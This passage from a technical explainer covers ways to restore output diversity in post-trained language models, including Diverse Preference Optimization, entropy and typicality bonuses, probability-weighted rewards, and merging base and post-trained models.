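Schaeffer and colleagues found a smaller effect from rewording the prompt. When they asked for unusual metaphors, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the responses they could classify. The number of different ideas did not rise significantly, and they could classify fewer of the responses.

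### Rewarding diversity during training

Preference training can also reward variety directly. Most such methods build on DPO, which follows from the formula for $p^*$. Solving that formula for the reward gives $R(y)=\beta\log\frac{p^*(y)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y)}+\beta\log Z$. The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when DPO compares a preferred response $y^+$ with a rejected one $y^-$:

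$$L=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{p(y^+)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^+)}-\beta\log\frac{p(y^-)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^-)}\right),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

DPO thus trains a model toward the energy-based optimum without computing the partition function. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) keeps this loss and changes how a program selects the pairs:

1. The model generates several responses to a prompt, and a reward model scores them.
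2. A threshold $\rho$ determines which responses count as good and which as poor.
3. The program takes the most unusual good response as $y^+$ and the most common poor response as $y^-$.

A response's probability under the model is one measure of how unusual it is. With this measure, the trained model used 35.1% more distinct words than Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and also scored higher on quality. The gain was 15.7% with word frequency as the measure and 2% with a language model judging diversity. For the story title "The Eyes of the World", the words "witness", "global" and "perspective" dominated 16 responses from a model trained with ordinary DPO. The new method gave more varied responses with a similar average quality score.

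The threshold is necessary because the most improbable responses are often bad. Loosening it increased diversity but lowered quality. The method also depends on a reward model that gives high scores to unusual but good responses. If the reward model favors typical text, such responses may never enter the good group.

Another option is to add a reward for entropy with weight $\lambda$. The KL penalty already contains such a reward, because the reverse KL divergence includes the entropy of the model's output. With a typicality bonus of $\alpha$, the optimum becomes

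$$p^*(y)\propto p_{\text{ref}}(y)^{(\alpha+\beta)/(\beta+\lambda)}\exp\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta+\lambda}\right)$$

Setting $\lambda=\alpha$ brings the power back to 1, so equally good responses keep their original proportions. However, it also weakens the effect of true quality. With $\alpha=\beta=0.1$, a response whose quality is 0.5 lower becomes 12 times less probable relative to a better one, instead of 148 times. Sampling whole responses at a temperature of $1+\alpha/\beta$ would give the same distribution, but decoders apply temperature to individual tokens.

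*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes dividing the reward for each outcome by its probability. If training treats the divisor as a constant, the average update is the same as in maximum-likelihood training on data where each outcome appears in proportion to its reward. The two correct answers that started at 60% and 20% would both end at 50%. But a rare wrong answer that the checker accepts by mistake would get an equal share too. The divided rewards also vary widely, since the reward for an outcome with a probability of one in a million is multiplied by a million.

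Developers can also combine a base model with its post-trained version. *Controlling the Diversity-Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models* (2026) takes the first layers from the post-trained model and the rest from the base model. Almost every such combination gave responses more diverse in meaning than the post-trained model's. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) keeps the two models separate and combines them during generation. It reports a better balance of diversity and quality than the other methods it tested, mainly because the responses differed more in meaning. Both approaches let developers choose how much quality to give up for variety without retraining the model.
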